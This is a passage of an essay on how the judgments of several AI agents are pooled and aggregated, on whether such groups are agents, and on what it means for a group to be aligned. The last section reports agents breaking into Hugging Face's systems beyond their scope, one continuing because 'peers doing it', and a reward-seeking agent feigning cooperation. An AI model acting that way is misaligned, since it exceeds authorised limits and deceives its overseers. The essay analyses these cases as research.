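A company can also leave the probabilities unrounded and weigh them against the stakes. If a good release gains 1 and a bad one loses 4, releasing is worthwhile only when the probability that both conditions hold exceeds 80%. At 33%, the company holds the change back, and it can still record a 63% probability for each condition.

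### What averaging loses

Suppose an automated test of the change fails, and two agents estimate whether the cause is the new code, the old code or a faulty test machine. Agent 1 gives these causes 80%, 10% and 10%, and Agent 2 gives them 10%, 10% and 80%. An engineer then finds that the machine works.

| | New code | Old code |
|---|---|---|
| Agents update, then the group averages | 69% | 31% |
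| The group averages, then updates | 82% | 18% |

In the first row, Agent 1 raises its probability that the new code is at fault to 89% and Agent 2 raises its own to 50%, so the average is 69%. In the second row, the group starts from averages of 45%, 10% and 45%, drops the machine and rescales the rest, which puts the new code at 82%. If the company withdraws a change once it is 75% sure that the new code is at fault, its decision depends on whether the engineer's finding arrived before or after the averaging. Dietrich and List point out that somebody could exploit this by choosing when to disclose information.

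The two results differ because averaging first makes an agent's influence depend on how well it predicted the evidence. Agent 1 had given 90% to the machine working and Agent 2 only 20%, so Agent 1 gets four and a half times the influence. That may be what the company wants, since Agent 1 predicted better. A system could get the same result by adjusting the agents' weights after they update, but it would have to store their earlier probabilities. Dietrich (2021) notes in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation* that weights based only on the agents' current opinions cannot remove the difference unless one agent's beliefs always prevail.

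Averaging can also make two things dependent for the group when every agent regards them as independent. All three reviewers in the release table regard testing and authorisation as independent, so learning that the change is authorised would not alter any reviewer's probability that it is tested. But it lowers the group's probability from 63% to 52%, because it discredits Agent 2, which doubted the authorisation and was one of the two agents confident about testing. Elkin and Pettigrew cite a result that a group which loses its members' shared judgments of independence will accept some set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Dietrich and List are less worried, because agents may regard two things as independent by accident. They think a group should preserve only those judgments of independence that reflect how the world's causes are structured.

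### Geometric pooling

Geometric pooling multiplies the agents' probabilities instead of adding them. For each possible state s of the world,

P(s) = c · P₁(s)^w₁ · … · Pₙ(s)^wₙ

where the constant c makes the results add up to 1. In the failed test, the group gives the new code 74% whether it updates before or after pooling. Evidence multiplies every agent's probability for a state by the same factor, apart from rescaling. Because the weights add up to 1, it multiplies the geometric average by that factor too.

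The result depends on how finely the group divides the possibilities, though. Before the engineer's finding, both agents gave the old code 10%, but the geometric pool gives it 15%. The agents disagree sharply about the other two causes, which lowers the geometric averages for those causes. Rescaling the averages to sum to 100% then raises the probability of the old code. If the company had asked only whether the old code was to blame, the pool would have returned 10%. *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms* says that geometric pooling, which it calls logarithmic, has marginalization consistency. This example contradicts that claim if the term has its usual meaning, that leaving out some distinctions does not change the remaining probabilities.

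Under geometric pooling, an agent can also veto a state by giving it zero probability. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) lists the lack of such a veto as a disadvantage of linear pooling, but a veto is dangerous if a model assigns 0% carelessly. If the three reviewers were completely certain of their original answers, each of the four possible states would get zero probability from at least one of them, and the geometric pool would not exist. Geometric pooling preserves independence in the release table, where it gives each condition 68% and both together 46%. Dietrich and List report that, like linear pooling, it does not always do so.

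### When agents know different things

If all the agents hold the same probabilities, such as 90% for "tested" and 10% for "not tested", both kinds of average leave them unchanged. This makes sense if the agents have all read the same file, but if each has found separate evidence, the group should be more confident than any one of them. For such cases, Dietrich and List recommend multiplying the probabilities without taking a root, which they call multiplicative pooling. If two agents start from 50% and independent evidence takes each to 90%, their odds of 9 to 1 multiply to 81 to 1, or about 99%.

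Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, derived the conditions under which each pooling rule gives the correct probability and confirmed them by simulation. Averaging is correct if exactly one of several interpretations applies and each is weighted by its probability. Multiplying odds is correct if the agents start from the same probability, are well calibrated and have independent evidence. For reports of 30% and 80%, averaging gives 55%, an equally weighted geometric pool gives 57% and multiplying the odds gives 63%. All three are above 50%, so counting only correct yes-or-no decisions at that threshold could not distinguish the rules.

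Multiplying the odds that language models report is risky because the models often make the same mistakes. If three copies of a model read the same file and each report 90%, multiplying their odds gives 99.9%, though together they have no more evidence than one copy.

*Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin, 2015) gives an example in which a group should not adopt a judgment that all its members share. Two people each draw a ball from an urn and put it back, without seeing each other's draw. In the urn, 10% of the balls are white and the rest are black. Each person reports the probability that the number of white balls drawn is even, counting zero as even. Someone who draws a white ball reports 10%, because the number is even only if the other person also drew white. If both report 10%, both drew white, so the number is certainly even. But averaging their reports gives 10%,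 and multiplying the odds gives a still lower figure. An observer who knows how the draws work can deduce the answer, and so could the two people if they told each other their reports. Agents with private evidence can avoid the problem by exchanging the evidence itself, provided they do so reliably.

### A decision that both agents oppose

A group can use its probabilities to choose the action with the highest expected value. To calculate an action's expected value, the group multiplies the action's value in each possible state by that state's probability, then adds the products. If the agents value the results differently, the group also has to combine their values.

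Suppose two firms, each represented by an AI agent, are considering launching a joint product. Firm 1 gains if most buyers are households and loses if most are businesses, while the reverse is true for firm 2. Each agent thinks most buyers will probably be the wrong kind for its own firm. Both firms get 0 if they don't launch.

| | Probability that most buyers are businesses | Value if businesses | Value if households | Expected value of launching |
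|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 0.9 | −1 | +2 | −0.7 |
| Agent 2 | 0.1 | +2 | −1 | −0.7 |
| Group, from averages | 0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 |

Agent 1's expected value from launching is 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × 2 = −0.7. Agent 2 gets the same figure from the opposite probabilities and values, so both would rather not launch. But the group averages the probabilities and the values separately and launches the product, which is an unendorsed decision. Geometric pooling of the probabilities does not help, because it also gives each kind of buyer a probability of 0.5.

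For each agent, the likely result is the bad one, but that link disappears when the group averages probabilities and values separately. If the group averaged the agents' expected values instead, it would get −0.7 and not launch. So whether the firms launch depends on whether the system collects one overall score from each agent or its probabilities and values.

Averaging probabilities and values can also lead a group to reject an option that every member prefers. In Elkin and Pettigrew's example, two people each expect a trip to the cinema to be worth 1, but their averaged probabilities and values make it worth −1, so as a group they stay at home. They add that a group's preference can reverse repeatedly as it describes the possible states in more detail. Describing the states in every relevant detail would solve this in theory, but nobody can list everything that the members care about.

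### The general results

Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*, showed that this conflict is general. They assumed that the group's beliefs depend only on members' beliefs, that its values depend only on members' values, and that the group adopts any belief all members share. They also required that the group never choose an option if every member prefers the same alternative. Only dictatorial rules for combining beliefs meet all these conditions.

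*Consistent Bayesian aggregation* (Mongin, 1995) requires only that the group choose as if it had one probability function and one value function, and that it respect unanimous preferences. It does not assume that the group combines beliefs and values separately. If the members' beliefs and values differ enough, the group must copy one member's probabilities or one member's values. Under a stricter unanimity requirement, which also covers cases where some members are indifferent, no rule can meet both requirements.

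A case with two agents shows where the pressure comes from. Suppose the firms choose between two marketing plans. Plan A favours firm 1 if most buyers are businesses and firm 2 if most are households, and plan B does the reverse. Agent 1 thinks businesses are more likely and Agent 2 thinks households are, so each believes that plan A will probably favour its own firm, and both prefer it. The group prefers plan A only if

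[P(businesses) − P(households)] × [V(firm 1 favoured) − V(firm 2 favoured)] > 0

where P and V are the group's probabilities and values. Both brackets must be positive, which is Agent 1's view on both points, or both negative, which is Agent 2's. The group cannot compromise by making either bracket zero, because it would then be indifferent between two plans that both agents rank the same way. Once it ranks the outcomes as Agent 1 does, it must also side with Agent 1 on every question where the two disagree about which answer is more likely.

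In the article that describes the urn, Mongin responds by dropping the requirement that a group always respect unanimous preferences. He imagines a poor country whose citizens all want a bridge to a richer neighbour. Some want it because they expect it to sweep away their traditional way of life. Others want it because they expect it to bring a little convenience and leave that way of life intact. Mongin calls this unanimity spurious and argues that it gives an outside organisation no reason to build the bridge, because the citizens' reasons contradict each other.

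The firms' opposition to the launch is spurious in this sense because the buyers cannot be mostly the wrong kind for both. Whichever kind they are, one firm gains 2 and the other loses 1. If the values are sums of money, the firms could agree that the winner will pay the loser 1.5, which leaves each with a certain gain of 0.5. Without such a deal, launching would expose both firms to a risk that neither accepted. Mongin's argument is about what someone should conclude from people's preferences, which the article distinguishes from the authority of a decision that people make together. If the firms gave their agents the right to refuse, two refusals are enough to stop the launch, even if the reasons conflict.

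*Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) proves that a group can average both beliefs and values if it is required to respect unanimity only on choices that involve beliefs its members share. Dietrich objects that such a group still does not update consistently. In one example, two men considering a duel both learn that one of them does not have a better weapon. The duel is worth −0.19 to the group if it averages their updated beliefs, but about +0.08 if it updates its earlier average. Dietrich proves that to avoid this, a group must average values linearly and beliefs geometrically, provided that it respects unanimity among members with identical beliefs and that small changes in members' views never cause a sudden jump in the group's.

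### Agents that share their values

The conflict disappears if all the agents have the same value function V, as agents of one principal might. Let E be the expected value of an action a under the pooled probabilities, and Eᵢ its expected value for agent i. Then

E(a) = Σₛ [Σᵢ wᵢPᵢ(s)] V(a, s) = Σᵢ wᵢ Eᵢ(a)

If Eᵢ(a) > Eᵢ(b) for every agent i, then E(a) > E(b), because the weights are not negative and add up to 1.

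Linear pooling never overturns a unanimous preference among agents that share their values. Elkin and Pettigrew use Mongin's 1995 results to show that every other pooling rule does so in some case. Geometric pooling does so in the failed test. Suppose that restoring the previous version on a spare machine is worth 1 if the cause is the new code or the old machine, and −7 if it is the old code. Both agents give the old code a 10% probability of being the cause, so both expect 0.9 − 0.7 = +0.2 and favour the step. Geometric pooling raises that probability to 15%, which lowers the expected value to −0.2. A company therefore has to choose between protecting unanimous preferences and getting the same result regardless of when evidence arrives. If the agents receive all the evidence before they report, and the system pools only once, the timing of evidence matters little and linear pooling is the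 better choice.

The system must also average the agents' probabilities for whole states, meaning combinations of conditions, rather than for each condition separately. Suppose each agent in the deletion example gives 10% to the condition it doubts and 90% to each of the other two, and regards the conditions as independent. Each agent then gives a probability of 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 8%, that all three hold, so the average is also 8%. But if the system averages each condition separately, it gets 63% for each, and multiplying these gives 25%. If a correct deletion has a benefit of 5 and a wrong one does harm of 1, deleting has a positive expected benefit when the probability that all three conditions hold is above one in six. The second method would then delete the database, even though every agent's own estimate is below that threshold.

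A developer can make the shared-values assumption true by having the agents report only probabilities, which a program combines with the company's value for each outcome to calculate expected values. This is practical when there are few possible outcomes and the company can assign a value to each. When the agents recommend actions or score them directly, their values come from their training and instructions. A security reviewer and a product manager built from the same model weigh a delay differently because the developer told them to. Models from different developers have also been trained differently on what conduct is acceptable, so a company should test whether they share values. It could tell every model that a deletion has a 95% chance of being safe and see which ones approve. It would need to try more than one wording, because Libert and colleagues found instability when they reworded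 scenarios.

The values need not match exactly, because small differences in values let linear pooling overturn only weak unanimous preferences. If no agent's value for any outcome differs from the group's average by more than d, pooling can overturn a unanimous preference only if the agents' average strength of preference is at most 2d.

A shared table of values does not help if the agents' probabilities already reflect their own values. A model trained to be cautious might report a 30% risk when its evidence supports 10%, and the company's table would then count the danger a second time. The model's choices may not reveal this because, as Dietrich notes, choices determine beliefs only if one assumes that an outcome is worth the same in every state. The company can compare the model's reported risks with how often the harm actually occurred, but it will have few cases of rare and serious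 harms.

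## Does a group that reasons consistently become an agent with judgments of its own?

Several rules that keep a group consistent can give it an answer that most of its members reject, which raises the question of whose judgment that answer is. In *Group Agency* (2011), List and Pettit argue that it can be the group's own, because a well-organised group can be an agent with beliefs and goals that it acts on. Critics reply that only the members have beliefs, and that a group's "judgment" is just the result of counting their votes.

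### The argument

*Group Responsibility* (List, 2019) defines an agent as anything that represents how things are, has goals for how they should be, and acts on its surroundings to achieve those goals. Even a thermostat is a minimal agent, because it registers the temperature, has a target, and switches the heating on or off to reach it. An agent in this sense need not be conscious.

The argument for group agents runs roughly as follows.

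1. A group that acts over time needs consistent judgments, because its later decisions build on its earlier ones.
2. Proposition-wise majority voting cannot guarantee consistent judgments on linked propositions.
3. The group must therefore sometimes hold a view that most of its members reject.
4. So nobody can work out the group's judgment on a proposition just from the members' judgments on that proposition.
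5. Anyone who wants to explain what the group does must therefore treat it as an agent in its own right.

A panel that votes once on a single question and then disbands doesn't need to worry about consistency, because it makes only one judgment. But if a company relies on a panel's record, a contradiction in it can lead different people to do opposite things, like the two engineers in the release example.

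The claim about majority voting is a theorem about what can happen, not what usually happens. List writes that a group must depart from its majority in "some logically possible situations". If a panel's members can always be ordered along a single line, the majority's answers are always consistent, so the group never has to overrule them.

Consistency can force a group into a view that most members reject only if the group must answer every question. Under a threshold above two thirds, the release panel never accepts anything that most of its members reject, because it takes no position when they disagree. *What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency*, a critique of the argument, quotes List and Pettit's answer that a group must generally avoid such gaps "to perform robustly as an agent". That answer is persuasive for the decision itself, since a company either releases a change or doesn't,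 but less so for the reasons, because a company can hold a change back without deciding whether anyone tested it.

### Reading the group's view from its members' views

The release example shows why the members' views on a proposition may not determine the group's view on it. In both cases below, the panel votes on the two conditions and deduces the decision from the results.

| | Case A | Case B | Favours release, in both cases? |
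|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | tested, authorised | tested, authorised | yes |
| Agent 2 | tested, not authorised | tested, not authorised | no |
| Agent 3 | not tested, authorised | tested, not authorised | no |
| Group | release | do not release | |

Each agent's opinion about release is the same in both cases, but the group releases the change in case A and holds it back in case B because Agent 3's reasons differ.

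Philosophers call this kind of dependence supervenience: one set of facts supervenes on another if the first cannot differ unless the second does too. In *Group agency and supervenience* (2006), List and Pettit argue that a rational group's judgments supervene on its members' judgments "set-wise" but not, in general, "proposition-wise". Proposition-wise supervenience is the same as the independence requirement in the impossibility theorems. Set-wise supervenience requires only that the members' complete judgment sets determine the group's judgments, which is true under every aggregation rule.

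However, a group can overrule its majority without losing proposition-wise supervenience. Under the veto rule, which accepts "tested" only if every agent does, the release panel concludes that the change is not tested although two of its three members think it is. The three answers about testing still determine that conclusion. List and Pettit therefore need the stronger theorem on dictatorships, which implies that a group with a richly connected agenda has to give up proposition-wise supervenience if it gives complete and consistent answers, respects unanimous votes and has no dictator.

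### What the argument does not claim

In List and Pettit's account, the members' judgments and the group's procedure determine everything the group thinks, so they do not claim that a group has a mind separate from its members. Briggs, in *The Normative Standing of Group Agents* (2012), describes their position as holding both that groups literally have attitudes that cannot be analysed in terms of their members' attitudes and that good explanations of groups should not invoke forces beyond individual attitudes and behaviour.

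Most collections of people are not group agents either. List and Pettit exclude markets and electorates, and List gives the example of pedestrians caught in a stampede. An organised group also has a way of deciding. List quotes a 1970 article by the philosopher Virginia Held, who observed that a full description of an organised group must include its members' method of deciding as well as who they are.

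List also denies that group agents are conscious, because consciousness seems to require dense feedback within a system, like that in the human cortex, and organisations lack this feedback. On this view, groups have no moral claims for their own sake. A company may have a legal right to own property, but only because such rights serve beings whose interests do matter.

### Is the group an agent or only a calculation?

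Showing that a group's views differ from its members' views is not enough to show that the group is an agent, and List argues for that separately. Economists explain what firms do by treating them as agents that pursue profit, and some theorists of international relations treat states as agents with aims and beliefs. List argues that if the best explanations of something must attribute a property to it, we have reason to think it really has that property, unless other considerations defeat that reason.

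An individualist can answer that we can explain what a group does without treating it as an agent. Once we know every member's judgment set and the aggregation rule, we can calculate every judgment the group makes. For three agents and a fixed rule, this takes a few lines of code, and calling the group an agent predicts nothing more. The reply is weaker for groups whose members influence one another. In the consultancies that Shen and colleagues tested, up to 16 agents exchanged emails before one of them wrote a proposal, and no short formula can derive the final text from the agents' initial views. An observer might predict the proposal better by asking what the consultancy as a whole tends to pursue.

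Moen objects that groups can also form false beliefs, and that treating them as agents then does not help us explain or predict what they do. Strategic voting can cause this. In the release example, Agent 2 tries to stop the release by falsely reporting that the change is untested. An observer who takes the group to believe this would expect further tests to change the group's mind, but they would not, because Agent 2's real objection is the missing approval. A single agent can hold false beliefs too, but new evidence about testing would normally affect its belief about testing.

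A different objection is that contradictory votes show only that the group chose a bad rule. *What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* comes close to this when it concludes that judgment aggregation is about how to design institutions, not about what kinds of agents exist. But List and Pettit infer an agent from what a group has to do to avoid contradiction, which includes choosing a better rule. The objection still has some force, because the designer chose the rule and the company supplied the goals. However, List's definition counts a thermostat as an agent even though somebody sets its target, so the panel can be an agent too. Because the definition is so easy to meet, showing that the panel meets it settles little.

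Sylvan's *How to Be a Redundant Realist* (2012) attacks the inference more directly. Even if a group believes something that few of its members believe, its belief may depend in a simple way on a weaker attitude that they hold towards the same proposition, such as a willingness to let it stand as the group's view. Agents 2 and 3 in case A might both think that the company should not release the change, yet accept "release" as the panel's position because they accept the procedure. The group's view would then match its members' attitudes.

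*What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* attributes a similar account to Kirk Ludwig, another critic. On this account, each member intends to support whichever option wins the vote, so the members end up with a common intention even if they began with different ones. This may describe judges who took office knowing how their court decides. It fits AI agents less well, because a developer can count an agent's answers without telling it that there is a vote. The agent then has no attitude toward the procedure, and the group's view may not match any attitude its members hold.

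### Evidence from courts

Courts are a natural test of the argument because judges often publish both their votes and their reasons. *What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* uses later citations to test whether lawyers treat the US Supreme Court as a single rational agent. In the 1949 *Tidewater* case, five justices upheld a law that let residents of Washington, D.C., sue people from the states in federal court, but they split between two opinions with different reasons, neither of which had majority support.

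The study looked for cases with this pattern, in which a majority agrees on a holding but splits over the grounds for it. An existing catalogue of 146 discursive dilemmas yielded five. OpenAI's o3 model proposed 24 candidates from public databases, and manual checks left 15, four of them already among the five. Two of the resulting 16 cases were too recent to have usable citation data, which left 14. GPT-5 classified each later citation as positive, negative or neutral. The study's reasoning was that judges who treated the Court as one rational agent would give reasons backed by only a minority of justices as much authority as the majority holding that rested on them.

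Later courts treated the majority holding more favourably than the leading opinion's reason in nine cases, less favourably in three and equally in two. The median gap was small, 0.034 on a score based on the balance of positive and negative citations. A test that uses the size of the gaps gives a p-value of about 0.04, but one that uses only their direction gives 0.073, or 0.212 if ties count against the hypothesis. The majority holding scored higher than both minority reasons in only seven of the 14 cases.

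Even a large gap would not show that the Court lacks a mind of its own. We often trust a person's firm conclusion more than the shaky reasons offered for it, without doubting that the person is an agent. Judges also have a practical motive for discounting a reason that only four of nine justices accepted, since the next case may overturn it. The study's more telling observation is that in every such dilemma scholars have found, the Court ruled as a majority of the justices wanted. The Court did not overrule its majority to make its ruling consistent with the votes on the reasons, so it is a poor example of the kind of group List and Pettit have in mind. The reported consequences fit their claim that inconsistency is harmful. Legal scholars describe the precedents from these cases as confusing, and after *Tidewater* some courts followed the votes on the reasons while others followed the outcome.

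Rich and Knowlton (2025), in *Courts as Multivocal Group Agents*, argue that courts can tolerate such inconsistency. In the Canadian case *R. v. Parranto*, nine judges split four, two, two and one over the reasons, and three of the four opinions supported the result. Such a court publishes its votes on both the issues and the outcome, and both can shape later law. Rich and Knowlton still regard courts as group agents, but argue that the discursive dilemma threatens them less. A panel of AI agents could also publish both sets of votes, but this works for courts because later judges spend time interpreting the conflict. A program that receives "tested, authorised, do not release" and has to act at once needs a rule for choosing which answer to follow.

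### Who is responsible for the group's decision?

In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank, and almost 200 people died. An inquiry found sloppy safety practices throughout the operating company, but nobody was held legally responsible to a degree that matched the harm. List calls such a shortfall a responsibility gap and argues that holding the group itself responsible can sometimes fill it. He concedes that such gaps do not prove that groups can be responsible, since some harms may be nobody's fault.

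According to List, a group can be held morally responsible only if it can make moral judgments about its choices and follow them, has access to the information it needs to do so, and has control over what it does. A corporation can meet these conditions if it has the right internal procedures. List suggests that the law could require powerful organisations to show that they meet them before they are allowed to operate. Under such a law, a ferry company that fell short would not receive a licence.

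Holding the members responsible instead is difficult. List considers a court whose judges vote in the same pattern as the agents in the deletion example. If members shared responsibility only for outcomes they voted for, nobody would be responsible for the court's verdict.

A rule based on making a difference gives the opposite result. In the deletion example, any agent could have saved the database by changing a single vote, so all three made a difference to a decision that none of them supported. Had all three accepted every condition, no single agent could have changed the result, and the same rule would have cleared them all. List therefore mentions a subtler test, which counts a contribution if it is a necessary part of some set of causes sufficient for the result. Any two "yes" votes are enough to pass a condition, so each "yes" vote counts under this test even if the vote was unanimous.

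These tests matter little if the members cannot be responsible for anything, which is probably true of a panel of current AI agents. Individual responsibility can then fall only on people in the roles List describes, who may have acted in the group's name, authorised it or designed how it works. For the deletion panel, that includes whoever chose the premise-based rule and let its output delete data without a further check. But List warns that these individual responsibilities need not add up to the group's, and a designer who had never seen the pattern in the deletion table might have acted reasonably.

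### List's comparison with AI systems

In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), List extends the argument to AI. A corporation and an autonomous AI system can both do things for which a human would be held responsible, even when no human is fully to blame. He proposes that regulators allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if developers have built it to function as a moral agent, or if somebody has agreed in advance to accept liability. Society would decide which settings are high-stakes, and his examples include military, medical and financial uses.

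In *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability* (2022), Da Silva rejects both halves of List's proposal. Nobody knows how to build a moral AI system, and banning all others could keep out medical tools that make fewer mistakes than doctors. Regulators can monitor such tools and withdraw the bad ones without treating them as moral agents. List's case for liability agreements starts from the premise that no person is fully responsible for the harm. Da Silva argues that it is therefore unfair to make someone pay for all of it, especially when the harm is as large as a mistaken military strike. A no-fault insurance scheme could compensate victims instead.

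Da Silva also thinks the comparison between AI systems and groups fails. A company consists of its members, some of whom have agreed to take responsibility for it, but an AI system has no members, and no board controls a tool that keeps learning after it is sold. If the company that makes or runs the tool pays for the harm, that is ordinary corporate responsibility and requires no new principle.

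The disagreement looks different for a panel of AI agents, which is both an AI system and a group. Its members are not people who could agree to take responsibility, but a company chose the members, the questions and the aggregation rule, and can change any of them. That is more control than Da Silva thinks a hospital has over an adaptive diagnostic tool, and it makes ordinary corporate responsibility a reasonable answer for a panel that one company runs for itself. Insurance alone would do less, because it would pay for the lost database without giving anyone a reason to replace the rule that led to its deletion. The case is harder when several firms each supply an agent, because there may be no single firm that controls the procedure.

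### What inspecting the members can miss

If a procedure restores consistency, the panel may act on a set of judgments that none of its members holds. How often this happens can be calculated for three agents that use a premise-based rule on k independent conditions. Suppose each agent judges each condition correctly with probability c, independently of everything else. The chance that a particular agent is alone in its answer on a condition is then

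d = (1 − c)c² + c(1 − c)² = c(1 − c)

The group's answers match no agent's answers exactly when each agent is alone on at least one condition. The probability of that is

1 − 3(1 − d)ᵏ + 3(1 − 2d)ᵏ − (1 − 3d)ᵏ

| Conditions | Agents right 90% of the time | Agents right 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.4% | 5.6% |
| 10 | 20% | 73% |
| 30 | 83% | 99.7% |

With a checklist of 30 items, even good agents will usually produce a set of group answers that none of them gave individually. The group's answers are often better, because the majority is right about each item more often than a single agent is. Agents that make the same mistakes would match the group more often than the table suggests. But an auditor who has read and approved every agent's complete answers has still not seen the answers the company acts on.

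An auditor who asks the agents only about the decision learns even less. In cases A and B, the auditor would hear the same three opinions about release, although the group makes opposite decisions. If the group uses a fixed rule, the auditor can collect the agents' answers on every condition and apply the rule to them. If an orchestrating model writes the decision, there is no rule to apply, so the auditor has to test the whole system on many cases, varying one agent's report at a time.

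A group that keeps a record of its decisions can drift further from its members. Suppose a panel of three agents decides in March that customer logs contain personal data, and in June that the company must delete personal data after a year. In August the developer replaces all three agents with newer models, each of which thinks the logs contain no personal data. If the panel treats its earlier decisions as settled, it will delete the year-old logs in September, although no current member accepts the reason. Human organisations also outlast their members, but a developer can replace a whole AI panel in an afternoon. An auditor who examined only the new models would find nothing that explains the deletion.

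## What should it mean for a group of AI agents to be aligned?

A company can judge whether its panel of agents is aligned by examining the individual agents, the answers they produce together, or its own power to overrule them. Each approach uses a different definition of "aligned," and a panel can meet one definition but not another.

### Four definitions

As before, P is the principal's permissible set, J₁ to Jₙ are the members' judgment sets and F is the aggregation rule.

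| Name | The group is aligned if | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Member alignment | every agent sincerely holds a consistent judgment set that satisfies the principal's rules | Jᵢ ∈ P for every agent i |
| Permissibility | the group's judgment set satisfies the principal's rules | F(J₁, …, Jₙ) ∈ P |
| Endorsement | the group makes no decision that all its members reject | every decision in F(J₁, …, Jₙ) belongs to at least one Jᵢ |
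| Control | the principal has authorised the procedure and can correct its results | none, because it depends on facts outside the votes |

Permissibility can apply to a single result or to the whole procedure. The second condition is stronger, and a procedure meets it if the group's judgment set is in P whenever every member's judgment set is. Majority voting doesn't meet it in the budget example, where the company can pay for only two of three projects. If each of three agents picks two projects at random, each of the three projects gets a majority in 6 of the 27 possible cases (22%).

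Endorsement applies to each decision separately. Requiring some member to accept the group's full set of answers would be too strict, because a panel answering a long checklist usually produces a combination of answers that no member gave.

Control consists of authorising the procedure and correcting its results. To authorise a procedure, the principal must know what it does when the votes conflict. A company that chose majority voting without realising that it could lead to overspending has not agreed to the overspending. To correct a result, the principal must see it in time to change it and have the means to do so.

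### The verdicts on the two examples

Suppose the company knowingly chose majority voting to set its budget and the premise-based rule to decide whether to delete its database, which it may do only if three conditions hold. The accounts department pays for projects a day after the vote, while a program deletes the database immediately after a decision to delete it.

| | Budget, majority vote on each project | Deletion, premise-based rule |
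|---|---|---|
| Member alignment | yes | yes |
| Permissibility | no | yes |
| Endorsement | yes | no |
| Control | yes | only if a backup exists |

The budget decision breaks the company's rule even though each project has majority support. The deletion satisfies the rule, but all three agents oppose it. Whether the company keeps control over the deletion depends on whether there is a backup, which the agents dispute. If Agent 1 is right that there is none, the company cannot undo the deletion. To keep control, it would have to check for a backup itself or make the program wait until someone has looked at the result.

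A group can also reach a permissible result when not all its members are aligned. Suppose two agents propose funding only project 1, and a faulty third agent proposes funding all three projects. The majority funds only project 1 and stays within budget. If the panel's supplier changes the aggregation rule in an update without telling the company, the company loses control, even if every later decision is permissible and has a supporter.

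Some procedures satisfy the first three definitions at once. For example, the group could adopt the complete judgment set of whichever agent differs least from the others, with a tie-break where needed. If all the members are aligned with the same principal, the result lies in P and at least one agent supports each decision. But this procedure is less accurate than majority voting on each condition. When three independent agents each judge 30 conditions with 90% accuracy, majority voting gets fewer than one wrong on average, while the agent closest to the others gets about two wrong.

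An unendorsed decision can be correct, so a lack of endorsement works better as a warning than as a reason to reject the decision. A company could send every unendorsed decision to a person, who may well approve it.

Correcting a group takes more than reversing its decision. If a manager changes "delete" to "do not delete" but leaves the votes on the conditions in the record, the record shows all three conditions accepted and the deletion rejected, which breaks the company's rule. A program that later reads only the conditions could still delete the database. The manager also has to reject at least one condition or record an exception to the rule.

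Corrigibility, or accepting correction, is among the properties that a group of agents may lack even when every member has them, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*. For example, Agent 1 may stop as soon as the company tells it to, but if it has already passed the task to Agent 2 and Agent 2 never receives the instruction, the work continues.

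### What recent studies mean by alignment

In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient*, Gerrit Großmann (2026) compares several recent experiments on groups of AI agents. Großmann points out that the experiments use different notions of alignment, and that none establishes that the agents were perfectly aligned before they interacted.

De Marzo and colleagues measure alignment against an agent's own default opinion. Their definition involves no principal, so permissibility does not apply. Endorsement does apply, but whether the agents endorse the outcome depends on when one asks them, because conformity can lead them to support an opinion that most of them would not have chosen at first.

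A definition of endorsement therefore has to specify whether it refers to the members' views before or after they interact. Earlier views are free of conformity, but they lack anything the agents learn from one another. If one agent shows the others a missing test report, the group may rightly approve a release that every member first opposed. Later views can hide disagreement. *Alignment as a Group Property*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lists "performative consensus", apparent agreement that conceals suppressed dissent, among the ways aligned components can produce a misaligned group. A company that records both sets of views can at least see whether they differ.

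Shen and colleagues' ethics score for AI organisations is close to permissibility. It takes its rules from Claude's constitution and uses a scale instead of a yes or no. A summary on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog describes the members of such groups as "individually alignment trained". This is a weaker condition than member alignment, because an agent can go through the training and still judge a particular case badly.

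Großmann also describes an experiment by Nakamura and colleagues (2026) in which agents share a cooperative objective. Nobody told them to collude, but when they could talk privately, some pursued conflicting goals and the group performed worse. The standard here is success at a common task, so a group that cooperates perfectly on a harmful task would count as a success.

*Deliberation and Drift* (Hung, Ward and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the alignment of an agent from that of a group. Four agents built on GPT-4o deliberated for five rounds about which casualties to treat first after a disaster, with prompts to justify their positions, reflect and build consensus. The utilitarian agent aimed for the greatest overall benefit, another followed moral duties, a third put individual liberty first and the fourth sought reward. Each began by following its assigned outlook, but their values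 then drifted and the group became unstable. The reward-seeking agent sounded cooperative while giving answers that served its reward.

Großmann reports that the study distinguishes intra-agent alignment from collective alignment, meaning whether interacting agents remain aligned as a group. That distinction is useful, but the experiment is weak evidence that aligned agents form misaligned groups. One of the four agents was designed to seek reward, so its conduct shows how a group copes with a bad member. The other three had different ethical theories and instructions to seek consensus, so some of them had to change position for the group to agree. If an agent is aligned only while it follows its assigned theory, any agent that changes its mind for a good reason becomes misaligned. The experiment also used GPT-4o, which is several generations old.

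Carichon and colleagues (2025) call alignment "a dynamic and social process" in the subtitle of *The Coming Crisis of Multi-Agent Misalignment*. According to Großmann, they call for simulated tests of how cooperation and competition can undermine the alignment of both agents and groups. Of the four definitions, this one is closest to control, since a principal that regards alignment as a process has to keep watching and correcting the agents. But a company that must decide within hours whether to act on a panel's answer also needs a way to test that answer.

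All four definitions concern judgments and decisions, but agents can also act against their own judgment. Großmann quotes an agent from the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agent recognised that the attack was outside its intended scope, then added, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue". Its judgment about the rule was correct, so it would have passed a test that recorded only such judgments.

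### Does alignment carry over from members to groups?

Großmann argues that alignment does not compose, meaning that aligned parts do not guarantee an aligned whole. If a developer relies on a model's alignment to show that it is safe to deploy, that alignment has to hold when the model interacts with other aligned systems. If the group needs its own definition and test of alignment, the guarantee for the model does not extend to the group. Großmann regards collective alignment as an important extension, but thinks it only moves the problem, because an aligned group will interact with people, institutions and changing incentives, and somebody will have to establish alignment again at that level.

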